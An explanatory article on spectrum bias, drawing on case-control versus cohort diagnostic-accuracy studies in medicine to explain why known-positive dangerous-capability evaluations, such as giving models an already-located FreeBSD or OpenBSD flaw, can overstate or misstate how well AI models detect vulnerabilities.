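# Spectrum bias in dangerous capability evaluations built from known positive cases

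## What detection scores measure and what spectrum bias is

Spectrum bias is an error in a test's estimated accuracy that arises when the cases and controls in a study differ in kind or difficulty from those on which people will later use the test. Physicians have written about it since the 1970s, because a blood test that separates gravely ill patients from healthy volunteers may do much worse on the people who come to a clinic. The same error can affect dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system could help someone cause serious harm, especially through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Many of these are known-positive evaluations, meaning that their builders chose the positive cases from those already known to be positive. A typical item is a function with a published security flaw or a DNA sequence from a list of dangerous pathogens.

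FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, for example, had a flaw for 17 years that let a stranger take over a machine that shares files over a network. A function copied a credential into a 128-byte buffer without checking the credential's length, which the sender chooses. In 2026 the security researcher clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, gave the file containing this function to two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B, and both found the overflow. The researcher then ran a scanning program built around the same models over the whole subsystem, about 50 files and 20,000 lines, and neither model's final list included the overflow. Gemma's list had 30 findings marked valid. The researcher checked all 30 against the source code and found only one real defect, an unrelated deadlock.

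The re-runs suggest that the models could still detect the flaw when they had to search for it. Gemma found the overflow in all 17 further scans of the file, and gpt-oss kept it in 11 of 14 further rounds of triage, so the first misses were largely bad luck. The false alarms were the lasting problem, and the single-file test could not reveal them because it scored only one known flaw.

### The two-by-two table

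Suppose an evaluator collects 100 vulnerable functions and 100 safe functions, and asks a model to flag the vulnerable ones. Every measure of detection is calculated from four counts in the resulting table: vulnerable functions flagged, vulnerable functions missed, safe functions flagged, and safe functions not flagged.

| | Truly vulnerable | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives (TP) | 20 false positives (FP) | 110 |
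| Cleared | 10 false negatives (FN) | 80 true negatives (TN) | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 80% |
| Positive predictive value, or precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 82% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 89% |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all items | 50% |
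| Positive likelihood ratio | sensitivity / (1 − specificity) | 4.5 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | (1 − sensitivity) / specificity | 0.125 |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | (TP × TN) / (FP × FN) | 36 |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.70 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items, here the vulnerable functions, that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of truly negative items, here the safe functions, that it clears. One minus specificity is the false positive rate, here 20%. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within a column of the first table, so adding more safe functions of the same kind does not change them. Predictive values, such as precision, are calculated across a row, so they change with the mix of safe and vulnerable functions. With 200 safe functions instead of 100, and the same specificity, the model would raise 40 false alarms and its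 precision would drop from 82% to 69%. One minus precision is the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false.

Medical papers sometimes make this mistake. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe a study of spinal abscess that matched two controls to each of 63 patients with the disease. Five of the patients and one of the controls had the "classic triad" of symptoms, so the study reported a positive predictive value of 5/6, or 83%. That figure holds only where a third of such patients have an abscess, and the investigators set that proportion by choosing two controls per case. Quoting the precision from a benchmark that is half vulnerable code as a forecast would be the same mistake.

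The likelihood ratio avoids this difficulty by describing the detector separately from the population. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, and the odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the invented sample, a flag raises the odds that a function is vulnerable from 1 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, which is the same 82% probability as before (4.5/5.5). Where only one function in a thousand is vulnerable, a function with the same flag is still very probably safe.

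The two remaining measures each summarize the table in one number. The diagnostic odds ratio is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one; it equals 1 for a useless detector and has no upper limit. Youden's J is zero for a detector whose verdicts do not depend on the truth, whatever its sensitivity. For example, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE gave several models the FreeBSD function before and after its repair, three times each (*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, April 2026). Gpt-oss-20b flagged both versions every time, so its sensitivity was 100%, its specificity was zero, and its J was zero. Sensitivity alone is a poor score because it would rate this detector perfect. Three runs on one pair give only a rough estimate, and clearbluejar later saw the same model leave the repaired version unflagged under a different set-up.

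All of this requires knowing which column each item belongs in, and the procedure that decides this is called the reference standard. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *How to Use an Article About a Diagnostic Test*, list biopsy, surgery, autopsy and long-term follow-up as medical examples, and they ask that every patient undergo the reference standard. A study that applies it mainly to patients who test positive has a further bias, called verification bias. Sensitivity and specificity have depended on a reference standard from the start. Feinstein, in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, credits Yerushalmy with introducing the terms in 1947 to describe how well a test does in confirmed positive and confirmed negative cases.

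A real codebase lacks a confirmed list of its vulnerabilities. In clearbluejar's first FreeBSD run, every flagged item has been classified, with one true positive and 29 false positives, a precision of about 3%. The cleared items include at least one false negative, the overflow itself. Nobody has checked all 20,000 lines for others, so the run's sensitivity is unknown. Evaluators use known positives because they provide the confirmed cases needed to measure sensitivity with little effort, but those cases may not resemble the ones in the field.

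### Spectrum bias

David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described the problem in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978. A study may misrepresent a test's performance in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) summarise it in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Ransohoff and Feinstein used the word "spectrum" for the range of patients, and others later coined the term "spectrum bias".

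The standard cautionary example is carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that many bowel tumours release into the blood. In 1969, investigators measured it in 36 people with known advanced cancer of the colon or rectum and found raised levels in 35, a sensitivity of 97%. Levels were much lower in healthy people and in people with various other conditions. The results raised hopes of a screening test. Jaeschke and colleagues report that when other investigators tried CEA on patients with earlier-stage cancers and on patients with other cancers or gut disorders, its accuracy "plummeted", and doctors abandoned it for diagnosis and screening.

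Later figures show that CEA is much less sensitive to early cancer than to advanced cancer. *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer*, a review in the journal *Oncology*, gives a sensitivity of 36% for stages I and II, 74% for stage III and 83% for stage IV, all at a low threshold for calling a level abnormal. In one series of 358 surgical patients, with a higher threshold, only 4% of those with stage I disease had a raised level. The choice of controls matters too, because CEA also rises in smokers and in people with inflammatory conditions or several other types of cancer, whom a doctor might want to tell apart from people with bowel cancer. The 1969 result of 35 out of 36 was correct for advanced cancer, but it did not hold for the early stages, where a screening test would have done the most good.

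Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simulation. People count as ill if some quantity, such as true blood sugar, is above a threshold, and the test measures that quantity with some error. A small error can change the result for a person near the threshold but not for a person far from it, so the test's accuracy depends on how many people are near the threshold. In one simulated population, the values formed a single peak, with many people close to the threshold. In another, they formed two well-separated peaks, as they might if the ill people came from a hospital and the healthy people from the community. With 20% of people ill in both populations, the same kind of test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% in the first, and 98% and 99% in the second.

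Because prevalence is equal there, correcting for it cannot remove the difference. In their example, a family doctor knows that about 10% of the practice's patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection. One report on a test for bacterial infection, with patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and controls from an orthopaedic clinic, gives 97% for both sensitivity and specificity, so a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection. A second report, from the general population, gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would make the chance 50%.

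Separate recruitment of cases and controls tends to select what Kohn and colleagues call the "sickest of the sick", who inflate sensitivity, and the "wellest of the well", who inflate specificity. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* (Newman and Kohn, 2020) adds the "wellest of the sick" and the "sickest of the well", who make a test look worse than it is. This can also happen with code, because a function just after its repair differs from the vulnerable version by perhaps a line, which makes it a much harder control than the ordinary code around it.

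Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, prefer the term "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias". They argue that variation in a test's performance between subgroups is a fact about the test, and misleads only if the analysis ignores it. Usher-Smith and colleagues also adopt "spectrum effect". Elie and Coste, in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (2008), keep both terms. They define an effect as any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups, and call it a bias when the likelihood ratios also differ, because a doctor who used the wrong group's figures would then give the patient a wrong probability.

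Their data on the cervical smear test, from 1,781 women, show the stronger case. Among women who came for routine screening, the smear had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%. Among women whom doctors had referred after an earlier abnormal smear, the figures were 93% and 60%. The positive likelihood ratio was 12.3 in the first group and 2.3 in the second. Both sets of figures are correct, and a report could give both without misleading anyone. The term "bias" applies when someone measures accuracy in one group and quotes it for the other, which is the usual worry with known-positive evaluations.

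### From the clinic to AI evaluation

The medical vocabulary carries over to AI fairly directly if one is careful about what plays each part.

| Medicine | Hunting for vulnerabilities | Screening DNA orders | Judging a model by a question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The model with its prompt, tools and reporting rule | The screening software and its alarm threshold | The questions and the pass mark |
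| Patient | A function or file | An ordered sequence | An AI model |
| Disease | An exploitable flaw | A sequence that could help someone make a dangerous agent | The ability to give people real help towards serious harm |
| Clinic | All the code in a project | All the orders a supplier receives | All the models, and ways of using them, that need a verdict |
| Reference standard | A working exploit, a reproducible crash or the maintainers' judgement | Expert review of the sequence and the customer | What people achieve with the model's help |

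Severity also has a counterpart in code, which is roughly how easy a flaw is to see. Fort gave eight models the isolated FreeBSD function, and all eight found the overflow, a textbook error. Fort then gave the same models the code behind a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system, where the mistake lies in how signed integers wrap around. One model recovered the full chain of reasoning and one recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust. Two flaws are a tiny sample, but the results follow the same pattern as CEA, with near-perfect detection of the advanced or obvious case and poor detection of the subtle one.

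The medical analogy is loose in several places, the first of which is search. Patients come to the clinic themselves, but someone has to pick a function out of a codebase before anyone can examine it. Fort divides vulnerability hunting into scanning a large codebase for places worth examining, detecting what is wrong there, triage, and writing the fix, with building an exploit as a possible further step. The eight-out-of-eight result covers only detection, and Fort says these were not tests of discovery across a whole repository. AISLE's follow-up post, *System Over Model*, reports that a simple scanner with cheap models finds real flaws across an entire codebase without hints. AISLE is describing its own tool, though it also reports that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed new bugs. This result depends on search as well as detection, so it measures something different from the eight-out-of-eight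 result.

The prompt can also affect a detection score. Giving a model one function and asking about its security hints that something is wrong, and Fort concedes that the prompt probably pushed the models towards finding flaws. The smear study offers a parallel from medicine. In the referral clinic, pathologists who read slides in the ordinary way, with the patient's history, had a specificity of 60% and a sensitivity of 93%. When two pathologists read the same clinic's slides without the history and settled their disagreements, specificity rose to 77% and sensitivity fell to 89%. The second reading changed more than the history, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the hint. Still, signalling that a case is suspicious plausibly changes how a detector performs, so an AI evaluation should count the prompt as part of the test.

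Code flaws also differ from a disease such as a tumour, which is in the patient, because whether a line of code is dangerous can depend on other files. Those files can determine who calls the function and whether an outsider controls its input. Clearbluejar added a step to the scanner that required the same model to trace each finding back to a point an attacker could reach. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to five. Most of the discarded findings had looked like flaws within their own few lines. In a benchmark of isolated functions, whether the surrounding code makes a function dangerous is settled in advance, which removes much of what makes the work hard.

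DNA screening differs from medical testing because customers may deliberately evade it. Someone with bad intentions can alter a sequence or split it between suppliers, so the positives that matter most may be those least like the entries on any screening list. The same sequence may also be harmless in a vaccine laboratory and alarming elsewhere, so assessing the risk requires information beyond the sequence.

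The analogy with diagnostic tests fits question sets worst. The model takes the place of the patient, but there are only a handful of models, and hardly any are confirmed to have the dangerous capability, so evaluators have little against which to calibrate a pass mark. Nobody can state the sensitivity of such a test as they can for CEA. The selection problem arises instead in the choice of questions. Evaluators need answers they can mark, so they choose problems that an expert has already solved and written up cleanly. A score on those problems estimates performance on similar problems, but someone trying to do harm would also face vague goals, missing materials and experiments that fail for no clear reason.

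### How an inflated score misleads

An inflated score can overstate what attackers gain, because it measures neither the search for a flaw nor the attack that exploits it. A reader who learns that a model costing 11 cents per million tokens found Mythos's flagship flaw may infer that anyone with a laptop can now find unknown vulnerabilities. For comparison, SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen findings. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against conflating finding flaws with exploiting them. When Fort asked the small models how to fit an oversized payload through the FreeBSD flaw, several had plausible ideas, which Fort did not test, but none suggested the method Mythos had used.

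The same number can make defenders seem better protected than they are. A maintainer who reads "eight out of eight", runs a cheap scanner and sees no alarm may assume the code is clean, even though the scanner's record on subtle flaws is closer to the OpenBSD result. A DNA supplier whose software catches nearly every sequence on a published list may likewise assume that any order the software doesn't flag is safe.

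The first error is cautious only if everyone reads the score as a measure of threat. People who work on AI safety sometimes treat it as prudent because they think it is better to overrate a threat than to miss it, but when a company cites the same score as evidence that its scanner works, the error overstates how well the scanner performs. Attackers and defenders also need different things from a detector. If a program has ten exploitable flaws, finding six is more than enough for an attacker but leaves a defender with four still open.

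## Why separately chosen cases and controls inflate medical test accuracy

Investigators usually measure a medical test's accuracy with either a cohort study or a case-control study. In a cohort study, they enrol people before anyone knows who has the disease, then determine who does. In a case-control study, they recruit people with a confirmed diagnosis (the cases) and, separately, people without the disease (the controls). The 1969 study of CEA was a case-control study, and known-positive evaluations of AI systems have much the same structure.

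### One test in two kinds of study

Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, describe a cohort study of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. The study included 1,295 consecutive patients who went to a family doctor with a painful leg that was swollen or red. All of them had a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment that clots release as they dissolve, and then an ultrasound scan, the reference standard, from someone who did not know the blood result. Those with a normal scan had another a week later. The scans showed clots in 289 patients. D-dimer was high in 271 of these, a sensitivity of 94%, but it was also high in 621 of the 1,006 patients without a clot, so the specificity was only 38%.

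The low specificity makes sense because the 1,006 people had sore legs for reasons other than a clot, and many of those reasons probably raise D-dimer too. If the investigators had compared hospital patients with confirmed clots to healthy volunteers, they would probably have seen far fewer false alarms.

How patients are recruited changes a test's measured accuracy. Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic with a suspicious symptom, and 200 of them have the disease, 100 in an advanced form and 100 in a mild one. Of the other 800, 400 have a condition that resembles the disease and 400 have nothing much wrong.

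| Patients | Number | Flagged by the test | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced disease | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Mild disease | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Look-alike condition | 400 | 160 | 60% |
| Nothing much wrong | 400 | 40 | 90% |

A cohort study here enrols all 1,000 patients. The test is positive in 150 of the 200 patients who are ill and negative in 600 of the 800 who are not, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 75%.

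Investigators in a case-control study might take their cases from hospital records. A patient enters those records as a confirmed case only if a doctor suspects the disease, orders the reference standard and gets a positive result. Someone with mild disease can drop out at any of these steps, so advanced cases are overrepresented in the records. If 80 of every 100 recorded cases are advanced, the test catches 72 of those and 12 of the 20 mild ones, so the same test now has a sensitivity of 84%.

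Few healthy volunteers have a condition that mimics the disease, because they lack the symptom that sent the patients to the clinic. If only 20 of every 100 controls have the look-alike condition, the test is negative for 12 of those and 72 of the other 80, and specificity also rises to 84%. Taking controls from hospital records may not solve this. Biesheuvel and colleagues point out that doctors order the reference standard selectively, and that some patients who test negative on it may have been given it for an unrelated reason.

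Losing mild cases changes only sensitivity, and losing look-alikes changes only specificity. In general, the sensitivity in a sample is a weighted average:

sensitivity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here s₁ is the share of the first kind of case that the test detects, w₁ is that kind's share of all the cases in the sample, and so on for each other kind. Specificity is the same sort of average over kinds of control. Recruitment alters the weights, and can move the result a long way in either direction:

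| Whom the investigators recruit | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the clinic | 75% | 75% | 9 |
| Cases 80% advanced, controls 20% look-alikes | 84% | 84% | 28 |
| Advanced cases only, all the clinic's patients without the disease | 90% | 75% | 27 |
| Advanced cases only, controls with nothing much wrong | 90% | 90% | 81 |
| All the clinic's cases, look-alike controls only | 75% | 60% | 4.5 |

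### How large the effect is in real studies

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) estimated the effect in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, using 184 published studies of 218 tests. They took the studies from meta-analyses, which pool several studies of the same test, so they could compare studies with a particular design flaw to studies of the same test without it. They measured the difference with the relative diagnostic odds ratio, which is the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with the flaw divided by the ratio in studies without it. A value of 1 means that the flaw makes no difference.

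The ratio was 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) for studies that recruited ill people and a separate control group, the largest effect that Lijmer and colleagues reported. The next largest, 2.2, was for studies that used different reference standards for people who tested positive and people who tested negative.

A ratio of 3 is easier to judge as a change in sensitivity and specificity. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a correct result in someone ill multiplied by the odds of a correct result in someone well. A test with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity has odds of 3 to 1 in each group, so its diagnostic odds ratio is 9. Tripling that gives 27. If the gain is equal in both groups, the odds in each become the square root of 27, or about 5.2 to 1, and the test appears to have a sensitivity and specificity of about 84%. A test with 95% of each has less room to improve and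 would appear to have about 97%, but its apparent error rate would still fall from 5% to about 3%.

Sensitivity and specificity need not rise equally, however. A sensitivity of 90% with an unchanged specificity of 75% also gives a ratio of 27, so we cannot tell from the ratio alone which of the two a design has inflated. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) reports consistent evidence that case-control designs affect accuracy. Across all the kinds of bias it covers, the effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity.

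*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006), by Anne Rutjes and colleagues, is a similar analysis of 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses that Lijmer's team had not used. Only one of the 487 had no design deficiencies. The last column below shows the main results of both analyses applied to the 75% test, again with the change split equally between sensitivity and specificity.

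| Feature of the study | Source | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | Apparent accuracy of a 75% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate control group | Lijmer and colleagues | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 84% (81% to 86%) |
| Severe cases and healthy controls | *Evidence of bias and variation* | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) | 87% (70% to 95%) |
| Retrospective data collection | *Evidence of bias and variation* | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) | 79% (76% to 82%) |
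| Non-consecutive inclusion of patients | *Evidence of bias and variation* | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) | 79% (75% to 81%) |
| Selection by referral for the test | *Evidence of bias and variation* | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) | 68% (62% to 74%) |

The figure of 4.9, which some people quote as "a fivefold overestimate," is very imprecise. It comes from only five studies in two meta-analyses, and its confidence interval includes both no inflation and a huge amount. The design greatly exaggerated the accuracy of a laboratory assay for one class of bacterial infection in one meta-analysis, but had a much smaller effect in the other, which covered CAGE, a questionnaire about alcohol problems.

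Non-consecutive inclusion means that investigators did not enrol each eligible patient in turn. Rutjes's team suggest that people studying a new test may leave out complicated patients, which would make the test look more accurate. They add that the test can look less accurate when the reference standard is costly or invasive and investigators leave out clear-cut cases.

The ratio of 0.5 applies to studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than by their symptoms. The team speculate that patients who are very probably ill may skip further testing, and that doctors may never test those who are very probably well. That would leave the patients whose diagnosis is uncertain, among whom most test errors occur.

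The interval around Lijmer's estimate is narrower, at 2.0 to 4.5, but it is not a range for any particular test, because Lijmer's model assumed that a design flaw had the same effect on every test. The 2006 model let the effect vary from test to test, and its intervals were wider even though it included more than twice as many studies. Both analyses are also observational. Case-control studies are often done early in a test's development, so they may differ from later cohort studies in ways the models did not capture.

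Research on individual tests shows the variation more directly. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* covers blood tests for antibodies to a mosquito-borne virus. For IgM, an antibody that appears early in an infection, case-control studies had a pooled sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 99.3%. Studies with at least a partial cohort design had 83% and 96.1%, so their false positive rate was more than five times as high. For IgG, a longer-lasting antibody, specificity was also lower in the studies with a cohort design (94.6% against 99.8%), but sensitivity was almost the same. The two groups of studies may have used different test products, which could account for some of the difference.

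Choosing cases and controls separately seemed to matter little for Xpert, a family of tests for the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, the reviewers removed four studies that had included controls not suspected of having the disease. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and the reviewers judged that overall performance had not materially changed. That is plausible, since other spinal diseases are unlikely to trigger a test for tuberculosis DNA. But the interval for the diagnostic odds ratio ran from 69 to 1,130, so a threefold inflation could easily go unnoticed.

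Galleri, a blood test for many cancers at once, has been studied with both designs. *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer* reports that in its case-control validation, the test had a specificity of 99.5% and a sensitivity of 51.5%, ranging from 17% for stage I cancers to 90% for stage IV. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) reports results for people aged 50 or over who were not suspected of having cancer. Doctors diagnosed cancer within a year in 440 of the 32,007 people analyzed. The test had flagged 173 of the 440, a sensitivity of 39.3%. Specificity was 99.64%, slightly higher than in the case-control study.

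Nabavizadeh and colleagues warn against comparing their sensitivity directly with case-control figures. They did not scan everyone for cancer on the day of the blood test, so they counted any cancer diagnosed in the following year as one the test should have caught. The mix of cancers also affects sensitivity, which would have been 54.9% in the same cohort without breast and prostate cancers. The 12-point drop from the case-control figure therefore has several possible causes, and how much of it comes from the severity of the cases is unknown.

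### When separate recruitment is harmless

Recruiting cases and controls separately does not necessarily distort the result. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call this a "two-gate" design because cases and controls enter the study under different criteria. A cohort study is "single-gate" because everyone enters under the same criteria. However, *Use of test accuracy study design labels in NICE’s diagnostic guidance* shows that reports for NICE, which advises England's health service, sometimes use these terms for other features, such as whether anyone knew the patients' disease status beforehand.

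Rutjes and colleagues argue that a case-control study meant to measure a test's overall clinical performance should closely mimic a cohort study. The cases need the same mix of severity as all the people with the disease in the target population, meaning everyone on whom doctors will use the test. The controls need the same mix of other conditions as everyone in that population without the disease. The number of controls per case affects predictive values but not sensitivity or specificity.

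Biesheuvel and colleagues checked this with their cohort of 1,295 people. They kept all 289 people with clots and drew controls at random from the 1,006 without, repeating the draw 100 times for each of four ratios of controls to cases. The accuracy estimates were on average almost identical to those from the full cohort. With one control per case, 271 of the 289 cases and about 178 of the 289 controls had a high D-dimer, so the apparent precision was 271 out of 449, or 60%. But each control represented about 3.5 people in the cohort. Multiplying the 178 false positives by 3.5 gives the correct precision of 30%.

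The result is expected, because random samples resemble the group they come from. This "nested" case-control design was possible only because all 1,295 people had already had the scan, so it saves money on the test under study but not on the reference standard. If the sample does not come from a cohort of known size, investigators do not know how many people each control represents and cannot correct the precision in this way.

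Separate recruitment is also harmless when a test does equally well on every kind of case and every kind of control. If all the values of s in the weighted average are equal, the weights make no difference. Xpert may come close to doing equally well on every kind of control.

Some case-control studies underestimate accuracy. Investigators may choose only controls who have another disease with similar symptoms, a variant that *Design classification and how it is related to critical appraisal tools* lists alongside the one with healthy controls. In the invented clinic, this reduces specificity from 75% to 60%, because such patients make up all the controls but only half of the clinic's patients without the disease. Errors in opposite directions can also offset each other. Combining advanced cases with these controls would give a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. Youden's J would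 then be 0.50, as in the cohort study, even though the sensitivity is too high and the specificity too low.

Rutjes and colleagues note that spectrum effects may be an advantage in the early investigation of a new test. If a test cannot tell gravely ill patients from healthy volunteers, there is little point in paying for a cohort study. A good result justifies more research, but it does not show how accurate the test will be in a clinic.

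Investigators may also have little choice but to use a case-control design when a condition is rare. In *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues explain that they used one to study hearing tests for children starting school because hearing loss was so uncommon. If a condition affects one child in 1,000, a cohort study needs about 100,000 children to find 100 cases.

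### Which parts apply to AI evaluations

The weighted average applies to any detector, including medical tests and models that examine source code. If a model detects some kinds of positive more easily than others, and a known-positive evaluation contains them in the wrong proportions, the measured sensitivity will be wrong unless the errors happen to cancel. The same applies to specificity and the kinds of negative. Fort's results on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws suggest that detection varies between kinds of flaw.

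Radiologists already apply this reasoning to AI systems that read medical images. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the concern that case-control validation divides subjects cleanly into those with the disease and those without it. Real patients may have other illnesses, or conditions that resemble the disease, and a system tested only on clearly separated groups may do worse on them.

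In medicine, the route to a diagnosis tends to favour advanced cases, and healthy volunteers tend to be easy controls, so measured accuracy tends to be too high. Evaluators of AI systems find their positives and negatives in other ways, which could favour easy items or hard ones. The error could therefore go in either direction, and each evaluation has to be examined separately.

There is also no reason to expect a ratio of 3 for AI benchmarks. That figure is an average across medical tests and the ways people recruited patients for them, and the effect varies widely even among those tests. Dividing an AI benchmark's diagnostic odds ratio by 3 would therefore be a guess. To estimate an equivalent figure for AI benchmarks, researchers would need many evaluations of the same detectors, some with separately chosen items and others with items from the target population.

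The nested design also tends to save less when the test is run on code. It saves money when the test is expensive and every patient's true status is already known. Running a model over another thousand functions usually costs little, but an expert can take a long time to establish that a function is safe.

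## Giving the model code already known to be vulnerable

The fix for a published vulnerability shows which lines were wrong, so an evaluator can give a model only the faulty function and ask whether it is safe. The answer is easy to mark, but the model has not had to find the function among thousands of others. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) criticises several earlier studies for testing models only on code from around each known flaw. Such tests cannot show how many false alarms a model would raise in a real project, or how useful it would be there.

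### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model searched for flaws. One copy ranked every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Other copies each examined one file, starting with the highest-ranked, and could run the program to test suspected bugs. A final copy checked each report and discarded the trivial ones. The FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws were among the results Anthropic made public.

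AISLE, which sells its own system for finding and repairing flaws, tested how much of this analysis small, cheap models could reproduce. Fort gave each model the vulnerable FreeBSD function and told it that the function handles credentials from the network and that the length field comes from the incoming packet. In this test, all eight models found the overflow.

The OpenBSD flaw is harder because a reader has to put three facts together. The function handles messages in which one computer tells another which ranges of data it has received, but never checks the lower end of a range. The numbers that mark positions in the data wrap around, so an attacker can choose a lower end that the program treats as both below one position and above a later one. The program then deletes the only item in a list and tries to attach a new item to it, which crashes the machine. Fort graded the eight models'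 answers A+, A−, B+, B−, C+, C, D and F.

A reader, Chase Brower, then pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort gave six models both versions, three times each. The models flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18. Gpt-oss-120b made no mistakes on the repaired version, Qwen3 32B made one and Codestral two, while Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-20b flagged it every time. The usual argument was that a negative length could pass the new check, but the length cannot be negative because the program stores it as an unsigned number.

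Together, the six models had a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 33% and a Youden's J of 0.33. The result suggests that some of the eight correct detections came from a tendency to call any such function vulnerable, but one function and its repair are too little to establish a general false positive rate. The paired benchmarks in the next section repeat the comparison over many functions.

Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, published a counter-test on 17 April. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models with eight runs each: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. When the models received the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability, they gave the right function as their main finding in 2 of 40 runs for FreeBSD and 1 of 40 for OpenBSD. This count is strict, because in another 8 FreeBSD runs and 10 OpenBSD runs the models mentioned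 the right function but put a different bug first, and a patient reader would have reached it. The remaining runs, roughly three-quarters of the total, missed the function altogether or returned nothing.

Semgrep also gave the models the function alone. Four of them identified the FreeBSD flaw in 31 of 32 runs, whereas the same four had made it their main finding in 2 of 32 runs on the whole file. These counts exclude DeepSeek R1 because Semgrep reports its results inconsistently, with five misses and three empty responses in the text but at least three correct identifications in the tables.

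Semgrep objects that AISLE's prompts came close to describing the flaws. That makes little difference for FreeBSD, because the models Semgrep tested did nearly as well with a plain prompt, so narrowing the code was enough. The hints may have mattered more for OpenBSD. In Semgrep's run-by-run tables, the same four models named at least one of the three facts in 24 of 32 runs, but all three in only 2. Every incomplete answer lacked the fact labeled "w" in the tables, presumably for wraparound, and Fort gives "consider wraparound behavior" as an example of the hints in AISLE's prompts.

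Two other tests gave models more help than a bare file but less than a single function. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, from another security vendor, Vidoc Security, had the model divide the known file into chunks (42 for FreeBSD). A separate agent then examined each chunk and could look up other files. Claude Opus 4.6 found both flaws in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD flaw. AISLE ran its scanner, which adds a security briefing and several rounds of triage, on the known FreeBSD file with six models. They detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs.

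| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw found | OpenBSD flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The function, with context and hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full, 1 in part |
| Semgrep | The function (four models) | 31 of 32 runs | 2 of 32 runs in full, 22 in part |
| Vidoc Security | The file, in chunks the model chose | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
| AISLE | The file, through a scanner | 13 of 18 runs | Not reported |
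| Semgrep | The file, with a plain prompt (five models) | 2 of 40 runs | 1 of 40 runs, in part |

The tests used different models and scoring rules, so only Semgrep's two rows allow a close comparison. In those rows, the same models can look almost perfect or almost useless on the same flaw, depending on how much code surrounds it. In every row of the table, a person had already picked the right file.

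### Reaching, recognising and confirming

To find a flaw in a codebase, a system has to reach the right code, recognise the flaw there and confirm that it is real. Its overall sensitivity is the product of three rates:

sensitivity = P(reached) × P(recognised, if reached) × P(confirmed, if recognised)

Suppose a codebase has 100 exploitable flaws and two systems search it. System A has the better model, and system B has the better search.

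| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the code | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Recognises the flaw there | 36 of 40 (90%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Confirms that it is real | 27 of 36 (75%) | 36 of 48 (75%) |
| Overall sensitivity | 27% | 36% |

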